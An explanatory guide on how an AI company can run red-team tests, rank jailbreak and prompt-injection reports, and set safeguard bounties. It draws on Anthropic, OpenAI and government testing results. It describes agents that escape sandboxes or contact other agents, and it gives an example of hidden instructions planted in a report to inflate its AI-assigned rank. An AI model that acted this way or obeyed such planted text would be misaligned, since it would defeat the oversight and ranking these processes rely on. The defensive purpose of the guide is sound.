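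Readers should not paste the sealed part into an outside AI service. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish its staff from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. The example company should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

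The ninth key practice is to notify the government, and the company should decide beforehand whom to call. CAISI is the natural contact for a model that gives real help with chemical or biological weapons, and CISA for a serious flaw in widely used software. If the company sees signs in its logs that someone is planning an attack, it should call the FBI. On the first call, the company should describe the problem without the details ("our assistant gives working instructions for a nerve agent") and ask how to send them safely. A tester who gets no answer from the company should be free to make the same call.

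### Tests that are too artificial or too secret

These rules make results less realistic. A harmless compound may be a poor substitute for the real one, and tests on a sealed network can't show what a model could do with internet access, which real attackers have. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh realism against the risk. For many tests, a saved copy of the relevant web pages on a closed network would be a good compromise.

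False information can distort a test too. Anthropic's models had read that they were offline, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks they might have behaved differently if the instructions had mentioned their internet connection. Testers should therefore tell a model the truth about its limits wherever the test allows.

Switching off safeguards has a similar drawback. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The example company should therefore report results with and without these protections separately.

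Secrecy is the harder problem, because outsiders cannot check material that is withheld from them. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the victims, while discussing full access for METR. Review by a trusted outsider is a reasonable answer, though the public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Johnson reports that critics complain OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research.

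A company can reduce the need for trust without publishing anything dangerous. It could give the sealed wording to a second chemist whom it did not choose, and publish both success rates. If the first chemist got 16 answers in 20 attempts and the second got 15, readers would have good reason to believe the finding. The company could also publish a hash of the evidence, which is a short code computed from a file. Editing the file changes the code, so a later investigator could check that the company had not altered its records. Recipes, jailbreak wordings and victims' data should stay secret, but the number of tests, the failures and the reviewer's conclusions rarely need to.

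### A checklist for running a test

Before starting:

- List the systems the test may touch, and give the agent the same limits in its instructions.
- Have the developer and the tester each try to reach the internet from every machine.
- Check that no fictional company name or web address belongs to a real organisation.
- Ask people who did not build the sandbox to try to break out of it.
- Give the agent a time limit and a way to report that it cannot solve a task.
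- Agree on stand-in tasks, what to record, who may read dangerous results and which agency to call.
- Name a person on each side who can stop the test at any hour, and rehearse stopping it.

Pause the test if:

- An agent tries to reach an address that is not on the list, uses a credential nobody gave it or leaves messages for other agents.
- Monitoring stops working.
- Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which is the limit OpenAI now sets.
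- The model gives a first working answer about a weapon. Secure the result before deciding whether anyone needs another.

Stop the test if:

- An agent has entered a system outside the test, or may have. Cut its connections, keep the logs and tell the system's owner the same day.
- A dangerous result has reached someone who should not have it.
- Nobody can explain how an agent got past a control.

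Testing should restart only when the team knows the cause, a new attempt to break out has failed, and an executive has approved the restart after hearing the remaining risks.

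## Handling reports, from receipt to publication

When a report arrives, the company has to acknowledge it, reproduce the flaw, rank it, repair it, retest the repair, tell anyone else affected, and publish. Software makers have followed these steps for years. The steps work well for the customer's report about exposed contracts, but the chemist's report is harder to handle at almost every one.

### What an AI flaw report has to contain

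A report of an ordinary security vulnerability can be very short. If a customer wrote "change the number at the end of the file's address", an engineer could confirm the flaw in a minute. But a company would learn very little from "your assistant gave me a weapon recipe", because the assistant's answer depends on the exact wording of the prompt, the model version, the settings and chance.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues that HackerOne helped to write, calls for standard AI flaw reports. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets explain the paper's case that AI developers should disclose flaws by default, since disclosure programs have worked for software. The paper also proposes a central hub to collect and analyse reports, because a flaw in one company's system can turn up in another's.

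A standard form for the example company could ask for the details below.

| Field | The chemist's entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and time | Version shown in the app; 3 December, 09:10 to 11:40 | The model or its filter may have changed since |
| Settings | Standard randomness, memory off, no files connected | Each can change the answer |
| Access | Ordinary customer account | A research account may have fewer safeguards |
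| Full conversation | Reference numbers, with the wording in a sealed attachment | Earlier messages can matter as much as the last one |
| Success rate | 16 of 20 new conversations | One answer could be chance |
| Meaning of "success" | Complete steps with correct quantities | Two people may count the same answers differently |
| Other wordings or models tried | None | The flaw may be wider than the report |
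| Who else knows | Nobody | A public trick needs a faster response |

"Randomness" is a setting, often called temperature, that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A trick may work 80% of the time at one setting and rarely at another.

According to CPO Magazine, the July 2026 guide from CISA and its partners recommends publishing minimum requirements for a report, including what proof to provide and how to structure the write-up. The example company should still accept incomplete forms, because someone who finds a flaw by chance may not know the model version, and the company can ask for missing details later.

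### Acknowledging and reproducing

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days and sends updates when it has noteworthy news. The example company could set the same target for acknowledgment, but it would do better to send updates every two weeks, even if nothing has changed. Otherwise, a tester who has heard nothing for six weeks cannot tell whether engineers are working on the flaw or have lost the report.

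To reproduce the customer's report, an engineer creates two test accounts and tries to open one account's file from the other. For the chemist's report, software sends the sealed wording in 60 new conversations, using the reported version and settings, and then repeats the test on the current version. If the wording fails on both versions, the company should ask the chemist about the settings before closing the case. If it works only on the reported version, an update may have blocked it by accident. The company should keep the wording, because another update could bring the flaw back.

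### Why the usual severity score fails for safeguards

Most security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and on the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether someone can alter data) and availability (whether the system keeps running).

The flaw that exposes the contracts scores 6.5 under version 3.1 of the formula, because an attacker needs only an internet connection and an ordinary account, and can read everything but not change it. That score is a reasonable starting point, although the formula doesn't account for how many businesses store contracts there.

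The chemist's report scores 0.0, because no data leaked or changed and every program kept running. A scorer might instead count the forbidden answer as a small loss of integrity, which gives 4.3. But tricking an assistant into writing a rude limerick would also score 4.3. Barlow (2026) concludes in *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bounty company Intigriti, that CVSS suits many AI security findings but not AI safety findings.

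CVSS has limits for software too, because it does not account for whether attackers are already using a flaw or whether the affected system is open to the internet. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on the score. Its replacement, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), produces a decision about a flaw instead of a single number.

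### A ranking that works for both kinds of flaw

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks after its Claude Fable 5 returned to service in summer 2026. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers judge how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

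Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Staff can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the flaw will take long to fix or becomes worse in combination with another unfixed flaw.

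The scale covers only cyberattacks, and the people scoring flaws may be rating their own employer's product. Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral body to own such a scale and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System is at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, but the concern about companies rating their own flaws is sound.

Until a shared scale exists, the example company can use a simpler ranking for every report. It starts with harm:

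- High: the flaw could kill people or do serious damage to many people or businesses.
- Medium: it could do serious damage to one person or business.
- Low: it could cause a small loss.
- None: the report goes to another team, such as product quality.

The company then gives the flaw up to two points on each of three other measures.

| Points | Repeatability | Breadth | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No success in 60 attempts | One request or one account | Takes an expert weeks |
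| 1 | Works less than half the time | Many requests on one subject, or several accounts | Takes some skill or an afternoon |
| 2 | Works at least half the time | Several subjects, or all customers | Anyone can do it in minutes |

A total of four or more raises the rank by one level, for example from High to Critical. A total of zero or one lowers it by one level, except that a flaw with High harm never drops below High. Harm comes first because adding the four scores could rank an easy way to produce petty insults above a difficult way to get a weapon recipe.

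Suppose a third report arrives, from a customer who asked for a birthday poem and got an insulting one. The company might rank the three reports like this:

| Report | Harm | Repeatability + breadth + ease | Rank | Deadline | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another business's contract opens | High | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Critical | Block access within 24 hours; finish the repair within 3 days | Every business whose files someone opened; regulators if the law requires it; the customer |
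| Weapon instructions in 16 of 20 conversations | High | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Critical | New filter within 3 days; retrained model within 90 days | CAISSI; other developers that may have the flaw; the chemist |
| One insulting poem, with no repeat in 60 attempts | None | Not scored | Unranked | Reply within 10 working days | The product-quality team; the customer |

The chemist's report gets one point for breadth because, in the company's own tests, the wording worked on many chemistry questions but on nothing else. It gets one for ease because building a convincing innocent task took some skill. If somebody posts the wording online, ease rises to two, and the company should put the filter in place within hours instead of days. If the trick had worked only once in 20 conversations and for only one compound, the total would fall to two points and the rank to High.

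The rank should also reflect what the product can do. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that can operate a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A hidden instruction that makes the example company's assistant rude would be a minor flaw, but one that makes it place orders could cost a customer thousands of dollars.

### Repairing and retesting

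AI has made some code repairs very quick. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July 2026 forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Three days is therefore a comfortable deadline for adding a permission check, if the company first blocks access to the files.

A weak safeguard usually needs a quick repair and a slower one: the company can train a filter to catch the reported method within days or weeks, and retrain the model later. In the Fable 5 case, the government's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the model on 12 June. Resilient Cyber reports that by 30 June Anthropic had announced the model's return with a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, a result that CAISI verified. But few companies will work that fast when they can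 keep selling the product during the repair.

As part of the repair, Anthropic set the filter to also block a wide margin of requests that were probably harmless. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered it while searching for academic papers on jailbreaks.

The example company's retest should therefore measure how often the attack succeeds and how many legitimate requests the assistant refuses. The company could run the chemist's wording 60 times, then 50 variations of it, then 200 ordinary chemistry questions from students and laboratories. If refusals of the ordinary questions rise from 2 to 30, the filter needs more work. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should run the test, and the company should invite the chemist to try again.

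After retraining, the company should retest the model against every jailbreak on file, because training that fixes one weakness can bring back another. If a slightly reworded jailbreak still works, the company should reopen the original case rather than open a new one, which would make an unsolved problem look recent.

### When several developers have the same flaw

Two AI models can share a weakness without sharing any code, because developers train them in similar ways. The chemist's wording might also work on four other companies' assistants. If the example company fixes its own assistant and publishes the flaw, it exposes the others.

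The Fable 5 case shows how easily people can overlook whether a reported problem also affects other models. Amazon researchers had allegedly got past the model's safeguards, and the government acted against Anthropic alone. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but a neutral coordinator could have tested all the models and settled the question within days.

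No such coordinator exists for all developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement under which signatories from the industry group share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including chemical and biological ones. This helps the large developers that have signed, but not the chemist or a small company outside the agreement. The central hub that Longpre and colleagues propose would fill this gap if developers trusted its staff with working jailbreaks.

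The example company should send the sealed wording to the other developers' security contacts on the same day, including those of open-weight developers. It should ask each developer to test its own models, since the developers' terms may forbid outside testing. All the developers should then agree on one publication date, but no company should be able to veto it, because the slowest could delay publication for years.

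### What the CVE list and the national database accept

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each published security vulnerability a number, so that a hospital and its software supplier can be sure they mean the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often the makers of the affected products, assign the numbers.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Under these rules, nobody may refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. A flaw that lets a hidden instruction make an assistant send out private files could therefore qualify. In October 2025, a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, covering prompt injection and bugs in the software that loads models.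 The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications around models rather than in the models.

Jailbreaks fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability less well. The definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which could arguably describe the chemist's trick, but the companies that assign CVE numbers tend to read it more narrowly. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels.

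NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this approach, arguing that a CVE number should identify a particular weakness that somebody can fix, whereas every model is open to some jailbreak. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that an attacker has poisoned during training, because users can identify and avoid the poisoned file.

NVIDIA is right that "models can be jailbroken" should not have a CVE number. The argument is weaker for a specific method of getting past one company's filter, because that company can block the method and retest. The CVE rules also treat evading a detector as a vulnerability if the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern and doesn't, so a company that advertises a filter against nerve agent recipes could find it harder to exclude the chemist's report.

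Even the flaw that exposed the contracts might not get a number. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, which customers don't have to patch. If the example company follows the same policy, it has to tell affected customers directly, because they won't find the flaw in any public list.

NIST's National Vulnerability Database takes the CVE list and adds details such as severity scores and affected products. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to do this for every entry, after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) reports that NIST added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. A small AI company should therefore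 publish its own severity score and list of affected versions, since NIST may never add them.

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database for the age of AI. It asked which tasks suit automation, which need human review, and how to connect the database better with disclosure programs. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST also asked whether current identifiers and severity scores are still sufficient.

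Comments closed on 13 October. If NIST acts on them, a separate list for safeguard flaws would be better than a new column in the existing database. CVSS scores would mislead readers, and an entry on a weapon jailbreak would have to leave out the jailbreak's wording. The entry could still give the model version, the kind of harm, the success rate before and after the fix, and the other developers affected.

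### Whether the federal clearinghouse takes safeguard flaws

The clearinghouse under Order 14409 is called Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) launched it in July with the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities and prioritizing them.

The Federal Register text limits Gold Eagle to software vulnerabilities, and the launch announcement does not invite reports of weak safeguards. AI is mainly used to find the flaws. The law-firm briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle checks AI-found vulnerabilities, removes duplicates and passes the rest to software makers through VINCE, a reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. People with traditional vulnerability reports should continue to use VINCE directly, and Gold Eagle does not replace companies' own disclosure programs.

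The chemist's report therefore belongs with CAISSI. A prompt injection that exposes customers' files is closer to what Gold Eagle handles, but the company should ask before sending it. It should also check its legal position. The briefing recommends relying first on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share threat information. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

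To start closing the gap, the agencies could take on jailbreaks that produce working cyberattacks, because Gold Eagle's staff already know how to judge whether an attack works. They would need chemists and biologists to judge whether a weapon works, and a Treasury-led cybersecurity office is an odd place for those experts.

### Fixed publication dates or longer secrecy

OpenAI asks people who report a security vulnerability not to share the details while it works on a fix. It then agrees a timetable with them, but sets no final date. The example company's safe harbor lets testers publish after 90 days.

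A deadline gives the tester some power. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI developers dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set the repair timetable alone and don't guarantee that they will act. Under an open-ended promise of secrecy, a company could leave the flaw the chemist reported unrepaired for two years and still be following its policy. Customers also have an interest in knowing about the flaw, since a school that uses the assistant might want to switch it off until the repair is finished.

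The case for longer secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Once a software company has a patch, customers can protect themselves by installing it. If retraining were still under way on day 90, publishing the chemist's wording would help attackers immediately, and customers would have no patch to install. Short deadlines are also becoming harder to meet. At the CVE forum, Daniel Larson of CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle even to confirm a flaw within the expected time.

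The best compromise is to announce the flaw on a fixed date but release the method only once the repair works. On day 90, the company and the chemist would name the affected product and publish the kind of harm, the success rate and the state of the repair. They would keep the prompt's wording secret until the retest showed that it no longer worked on any affected model. That might never happen for open-weight models, in which case wording that elicits a weapon recipe should stay secret indefinitely.

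Someone outside the company should approve any delay to the announcement itself. One 30-day extension, with a written reason, would be enough for most cases. The company should announce sooner if attackers are already using the method, because secrecy then protects only the company.

### Reports written by AI

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have dealt with two different floods of AI-written reports. The first was junk, and it grew so intense during 2025 and early 2026 that they closed their bounty program on 1 February 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), from the blog of curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg.

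The curl project started taking reports through HackerOne again in March, and the junk reports had stopped. But reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was more than double that of earlier years. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024. By May, the project was getting more than one report a day. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg saying that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

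At one report a day, a 15% confirmation rate means about 55 real vulnerabilities a year. Rejecting every report that looks AI-written would have kept out junk in 2025, but it would now discard most of the useful reports. Curl's experience is probably common. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, though he called his poll unscientific.

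Curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers were relieved to have time for new features and holidays, and that only one person tried to report a vulnerability during the pause. The CVE Program had warned them that its rules require a reply within 72 hours for some critical flaws. The maintainers answered that the program could assign a CVE number without them in an emergency, but no emergency occurred. Stenberg admitted that he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

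A company that sells an AI assistant should not copy the pause, because only its own staff can fix a flaw in its servers. It can instead reduce the work of checking reports. For a jailbreak, software can run the submitted prompt 20 times before anyone reads the report, and move the report to the front of the queue if any attempt succeeds. Staff should still look briefly at reports with no successes, since a jailbreak that works 5% of the time will often fail 20 times in a row.

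Grouping reports also helps, because an AI tool can generate 500 variations of one jailbreak in an afternoon. The CVE rules separate vulnerabilities partly by whether each can be fixed independently, and the company can apply the same test. If one change to the filter blocks all 500 variations, they count as one flaw and get a single rank and deadline.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers a useful standard for testers who rely on AI. AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in other people's software must provide reproducible evidence, have a person check it and look for duplicates. They must also notify the supplier before publishing and suggest a repair where possible. The example company could ask the same of anyone who sends it more than, say, ten reports a month.

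Using AI to rank the reports is riskier. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight language models on 240 bounty reports whose CVSS scores the supplier and the researcher had already agreed. The paper warns that consistently inflated scores do more damage than random errors, because they change the order of repairs without anyone noticing. A persuasive report on a trivial flaw could be ranked ahead of the exposed contracts. A report can also contain hidden instructions to the model that reads it, such as to mark the flaw Critical. The company can let AI summarise reports and find duplicates. But a person should set the rank for anything that might be High or Critical, and check a random sample of the reports that the AI ranked lower.

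## Setting rewards and judging what a programme finds

The rewards a company offers largely determine which reports it gets. If the example company copied the public terms of the biggest AI developers, it would pay well for the exposed contracts and probably nothing for the chemist's jailbreak.

### Bounty terms at four developers

Security bounties pay for flaws that expose data, accounts or systems, while safeguard bounties pay for jailbreaks, which are ways to get forbidden help from a model. OpenAI and Anthropic run both kinds under separate rules. Google and Microsoft pay for security flaws in their AI products but not for jailbreaks.

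| Program | What it pays for | Maximum reward | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and products | $100,000 | Anyone |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | $7,500 | Anyone |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks that answer set questions on biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
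| Anthropic security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | None given in the policy text | Anyone not under US sanctions |
| Anthropic safeguards | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Approved applicants |
| Google AI | Rogue actions, data theft, model theft, help with phishing | $30,000 | Anyone |
| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws that affect other users | $30,000, or more at its discretion | Anyone eligible |

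OpenAI raised the ceiling from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported that the program had by then rewarded 209 submissions in just under two years. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the safety bounty for abuse that does not count as a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the safety bounty's maximum as $7,500, so a tester skilled at both kinds of work has a strong financial reason to look for security vulnerabilities instead.

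Under terms from October 2025, Google's top base reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (2025), another reason to take complaints about content through the buttons in Google's products is that the buttons record the model version and the user's context.

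None of these programs would clearly pay the chemist. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a definite fix. The two safeguard bounties cover biology, not chemistry, and the chemist would have had to join one before finding anything. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* accepts reports of harmful content through a general reporting form but does not normally pay for them.

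Anthropic and OpenAI pay mainly for universal jailbreaks because a beginner needs correct help with many steps. That is a sensible use of the largest rewards. But the example company's scope statement also accepts narrow jailbreaks for weapons, so the company should pay for those too, though less than for broad ones.

OpenAI's safety bounty also accepts a hidden instruction only if it hijacks an agent at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports easy to check, but it excludes some dangerous flaws. If 1,000 customers' assistants read a page whose hidden instruction works 20% of the time, it will hijack about 200 of them. A company could halve the reward for flaws with a low success rate instead of refusing to pay.

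Both safeguard bounties require a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that they take part, but may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The security programs allow more disclosure. In its May 2026 security bounty policy, Anthropic asks testers only to wait for its written confirmation before publishing. Microsoft expects testers to coordinate publication with it.

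### A reward schedule for the example company

The simplest reward schedule sets a sum for each rank the company already gives its reports. The company might pay $12,000 for a Critical flaw, $4,000 for a High one and $1,000 for a Medium one, and publicly thank people who report Low ones. The customer and the chemist would then both get $12,000. Testers could no longer earn more by looking for file-access flaws instead of weapons-related ones, and the company would not have to argue separately about how much to pay for each jailbreak.

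Report quality also affects payment. On 20 October, Microsoft (2026) began marking every bounty report as Complete or Not Complete. A Complete report includes clear steps, a reliable demonstration, the conditions an attacker needs and, as far as possible, the underlying cause. In the Copilot program, a critical flaw in access control earns $20,000 if the report is Complete and $2,000 if it is not. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission.

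A tenfold difference in reward gives professionals reason to write careful reports, and it should discourage people who paste in AI tool output. But it would be harsh on the example company's customer, who could not explain the cause, so the company should give people two weeks to complete a report before it sets the reward.

GitHub chose a different remedy and now runs both a public and a private scheme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). A private scheme reduces the number of poor reports, but it keeps out newcomers unless they can join it through the public one.

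### Anthropic's safeguard bounties

The best public evidence on safeguard bounties comes from Anthropic. In its first bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype filter, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

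No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required similar detail, the best participant got six. The team estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

One report that at first looked like a full success turned out to involve an ordinary programming error, which let a little more text through after the filter had flagged an answer. The error weakened the safeguard, but a test of the filter alone would have missed it.

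The result is good evidence about the prototype, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical filter, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it with automated attacks. The 4,720 hours of human effort therefore went into testing the prototype, not the version that customers could have used.

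Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a later round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports what testers found in several successive filters. It counts an attack as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

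| Filter | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| New design, which reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version of the new design | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Anthropic made the new design in response to weaknesses that testing had exposed in the old one, so here the tests led to a substantial repair. The size of the improvement is less certain. If the first two filters were equally easy to break and each flaw turned up independently, testers would still find two or fewer of the 15 flaws in the new one about 25% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage version.

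Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage filter that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it may be their most useful result for anyone judging a bounty, because a company relying on the bounty alone would have overestimated its filter's strength.

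The final version combined several of these methods and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers found no universal jailbreak against it in more than 1,700 hours. All the researchers work for Anthropic, and software graded the answers, so an outside team with its own experts should repeat the test before anyone treats the question as settled.

The first bounty also suggests a problem with prizes. If one participant had won the full $15,000, it would have come to about $3 for each hour the participants spent in total. People may accept that for interest or reputation, but a chemist with a full-time job probably won't. To test for weapons risks, the example company should pay a few specialists by the day and add a bonus for a serious finding. It would then also get a written account from the specialists who find nothing.

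### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has published the terms of its biology bounties but few results. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to write a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Smaller awards for partial success were at the company's discretion.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcement doesn't state how many people took part, how long they tried or whether anyone won. The higher reward might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find or that too few good testers had applied, so it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

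Paying only the first winner also gives other participants little reason to keep looking once somebody wins, even though a second jailbreak might need a different repair. OpenAI's July terms no longer mention the first winner. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, which is the better rule.

### Competitions on agents and joint government tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* tested whether a model would give out information, while Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, has tested what agents will do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest supported by Britain's AI Security Institute. Participants competed for money by trying to make agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

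That is a success rate of about 3%. It is not comparable with the rates for Anthropic's filters, because a single broken rule counted as a success here. The contest shows that agents from many developers shared the weakness. The 3% is much less informative, because people tend to repeat attacks that work and give up on those that don't.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has since turned the idea into a series of contests on hidden instructions, with at least one each quarter from late 2025 to August 2026. CAISSI, the British institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped to build the contest. The scenarios cover irreversible harm, such as deleted data or money sent to the wrong account. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty on agents as customers use them. Reflection, itself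 a sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

Regular contests are more useful than a single large one. If the organisers keep some scenarios unchanged and private, they can see whether a new model resists attacks better than last quarter's. They should also keep the prizes steady, because a bigger prize attracts better attackers and can make an improved model look worse.

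Government testers have found fewer flaws, but the developers have said more about the repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described joint work with CAISI and the British institute. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them to take control of a session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about the company's biological safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of its own safeguards after the government teams got past them. These accounts come from the companies, but a description of a flaw and the date it was fixed are still better evidence than a statement that testing took place.

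At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from eight companies. The exercise showed that members of the public could do this work in large numbers, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Participants had 50 minutes each, and the models were far less capable than today's.

### What a valid finding costs

Suppose the example company has $200,000 for its bounty this year. It gets 200 reports, and 30 of them (15%) describe real flaws: three Critical, nine High and 18 Medium. Staff time costs $100 an hour.

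| Cost | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 3 × $12,000 + 9 × $4,000 + 18 × $1,000 | $90,000 |
| Checking valid reports | 30 × 15 hours × $100 | $45,000 |
| Rejecting invalid reports | 170 × 2 hours × $100 | $34,000 |
| Platform fees | Fixed | $31,000 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

Each valid finding costs about $6,700 ($200,000 ÷ 30), excluding repairs. If AI tools lead to another 200 invalid reports, rejecting them takes 400 more hours and raises the cost per valid finding to $8,000.

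Large companies pay similar amounts in rewards alone. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 each (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*). Google's invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or up to about $5,700 per report, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google doesn't state how many of the reports were valid.

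By that October, Google had paid a total of about $430,000 for AI-related issues. If both totals count the same rewards, one event accounts for nearly all the money. A small company might therefore do better to invite 15 good testers for a week than to offer modest rewards all year.

Cost per finding helps a company plan its budget but is a poor measure of success. A careless company will get cheap findings because its systems are full of flaws. As it fixes the easy ones, the cost per finding should rise. If nobody succeeds in a safeguard bounty, there is no cost per finding, so the company should report the cost per hour of testing instead.

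### What 300 failures establish

Suppose testers try 300 times to get a weapon recipe from the repaired assistant and fail every time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, because 0.05 is close to e⁻³.

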